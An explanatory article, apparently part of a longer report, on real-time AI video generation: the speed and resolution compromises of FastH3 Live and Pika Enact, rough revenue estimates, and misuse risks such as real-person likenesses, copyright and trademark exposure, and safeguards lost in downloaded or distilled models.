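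The RTX 5090 needs 19.2 seconds to make a 15-second clip, so *FastH3 Live* slows the clip down. H3 produces 24 frames a second, and the stream plays them at 18, so the clip lasts 20.1 seconds and the next one is ready just before it ends. The program also stretches the sound without lowering its pitch. Everything moves at three-quarters speed, which looks deliberate in a shot of surf but odd when people walk or talk. By the same calculation, a clip made in six steps would have to play at about 14 frames a second, or 59% of normal speed.

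The picture size is also a compromise. Below about 200,000 pixels per frame, large colored flares appeared in some scenes. The stream is square because the decoder works in square tiles and takes about as long for a partly filled tile as for a full one. A frame of 448 by 448 pixels needs four tiles, so it decodes faster than a smaller widescreen frame of 576 by 320, which needs six.

Such a stream responds slowly. A viewer's suggestion can affect only a clip that the computer hasn't started generating, so it may take half a minute or more to appear. Faster generation alone doesn't fix this, because H3 Flex compares every moment of a clip with every other while denoising and finishes the whole clip at once. Even if a 15-second clip took only 7 seconds to generate, a director who wanted to move an actor would have to wait for a whole new clip.

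### Pika Enact

On November 18, 2026, Pika previewed Enact, a more responsive system that it says it built on H3 Flex. Enact generates picture and sound in chunks of less than a second and carries the state of the scene from one chunk to the next, so an instruction can take effect while the scene is running.

Suppose each chunk lasts half a second and takes 0.4 seconds to generate. An instruction that just misses the start of one chunk waits 0.4 seconds for that chunk to finish and another 0.4 for the next to be generated. The response takes up to 0.8 seconds, plus network delay and any video already waiting to play. Shorter chunks reduce the delay, but they leave the model less time to plan each movement and add more joins where the picture could drift.

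Users can drag a person or object to a new place with the mouse, and the model adjusts the pose, lighting and shadows. They can also move the camera or speak to the actors. Each actor is a separate AI agent with its own personality, according to The Rundown AI, and remembers notes from earlier takes within a session. After rehearsing a scene, users call "Action" to start a new take.

Enact's performance doesn't confirm the speed claimed for H3 Flex, because making a clip model work in short chunks requires changes to how it runs and usually more training, so the two systems can differ in speed and quality. Pika's camera test ran on eight B300s at 24 frames a second and 640 by 480 pixels, less than a third as many pixels as a 768p frame. Pika shortened its demonstration of the actors, so viewers can't judge every delay, and it hasn't opened Enact to the public.

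Pika's *Introducing Real-Time Video Chat for Agents* (2026) presented an earlier live system, PikaStream 1.0, in April, four months before MiniMax released H3's weights. PikaStream lets a person talk face to face with an AI agent in a Google Meet call. A talking face is easier to generate than a set with several actors and a moving camera. Google announced Genie 4, another interactive system, on the same day as Enact. The Rundown AI reports that Google still lists camera delay, physical interaction, precise sound and long-lasting consistency as research problems.

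### Whether fast video pays

Pika's prices don't show whether the company makes money, but they allow a rough estimate of its revenue per chip-hour. If H3 Flex ran on eight B300s with the same overhead as FastH3, a 15-second clip would take 11.6 seconds to generate and use 93 chip-seconds. At a cent per second of video, the clip would earn 15 cents, or about $5.80 per chip-hour, which would have to cover hardware, electricity, idle machines and staff. Pika may use more or fewer chips, and may charge more than this starting rate for 768p video, so its real margin could be very different.

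Live video would be harder to sell at the same rate of a cent per second. If one user occupies all eight chips, as in Enact's camera test, an hour of video brings in $36, or $4.50 per chip-hour. The user would also have to pay while thinking about the next instruction, because the scene keeps playing. Pika hasn't announced a price for Enact.

The market for either product is still uncertain. The Rundown AI suggests that directors could use Enact to plan where actors stand and how the camera moves before filming. Low resolution and a few errors are acceptable for planning, so this use seems more realistic in the near term than finished films. Viewers may watch an endless AI stream out of curiosity, but a business would need them to come back.

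### Misuse and safeguards

The character list in *FastH3 Live* is mostly actors and their roles, so the stream shows the likenesses of real people. Its developer tells users not to present the footage as real, imply an endorsement, or make sexual or defamatory material. The developer considers live prompts from viewers the most dangerous feature and expects an audience to test the limits within minutes.

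Live video leaves little time for checking. A system that generates 15 seconds of video every 7 seconds makes more than two hours of footage per hour, so one person watching at normal speed couldn't review it all. Screening the prompts is quicker, but an innocent prompt can still produce a recognizable face. A streamer who also wants to check the picture has to delay the broadcast, which makes it less interactive. *FastH3 Live* recommends screening both the prompts and the picture, and keeping a label on screen saying the video is AI-generated, since people who join late won't see an earlier notice.

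Low prices also help people who want to mislead. At Pika's starting rate, 100 versions of a 15-second clip cost $15, and they need only one that looks convincing. They still have to get people to watch and believe the video, and cheaper generation doesn't directly make that easier.

Copyright is a problem for the model's makers as well as its users. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in September 2025 over its earlier Hailuo video service. According to *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026), the studios accuse MiniMax of training on their works without permission and letting users generate Marvel and Star Wars characters. In May 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case. The lawsuit doesn't concern H3 Flex, but a ruling on how MiniMax may train its models could affect anyone who builds on them.

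Users can face trademark claims over logos they didn't ask for. Atlas Cloud describes an official H3 demonstration in which the prompt named a sportswear company's website as a style reference and included a photograph of a shoe. The prompt didn't ask for a logo, but the company's logo and product name were legible in the clip. Under the Community License, the user would be liable for publishing it. MiniMax's hosted service promises some protection against copyright and patent claims, but not against trademark claims.

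Hosted services have the strongest safeguards. MiniMax lists protection of minors, copyright measures and content filters for its own services. A downloaded model runs without those filters unless the user adds them, and some people want a model without them. The developer of an uncensored version of another video model asked on MiniMax's licence page whether the rules would allow an uncensored version of H3.

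Training can also unintentionally change what a model will generate. If the original H3 tends to avoid certain images, a few-step student might only partly copy that tendency, because its training rewards matching the teacher on a particular set of prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test this when they developed PDMD. A tester could check H3 Flex by giving it and the original H3 the same harmful prompts, without outside filters, and counting how often each produced the forbidden content.
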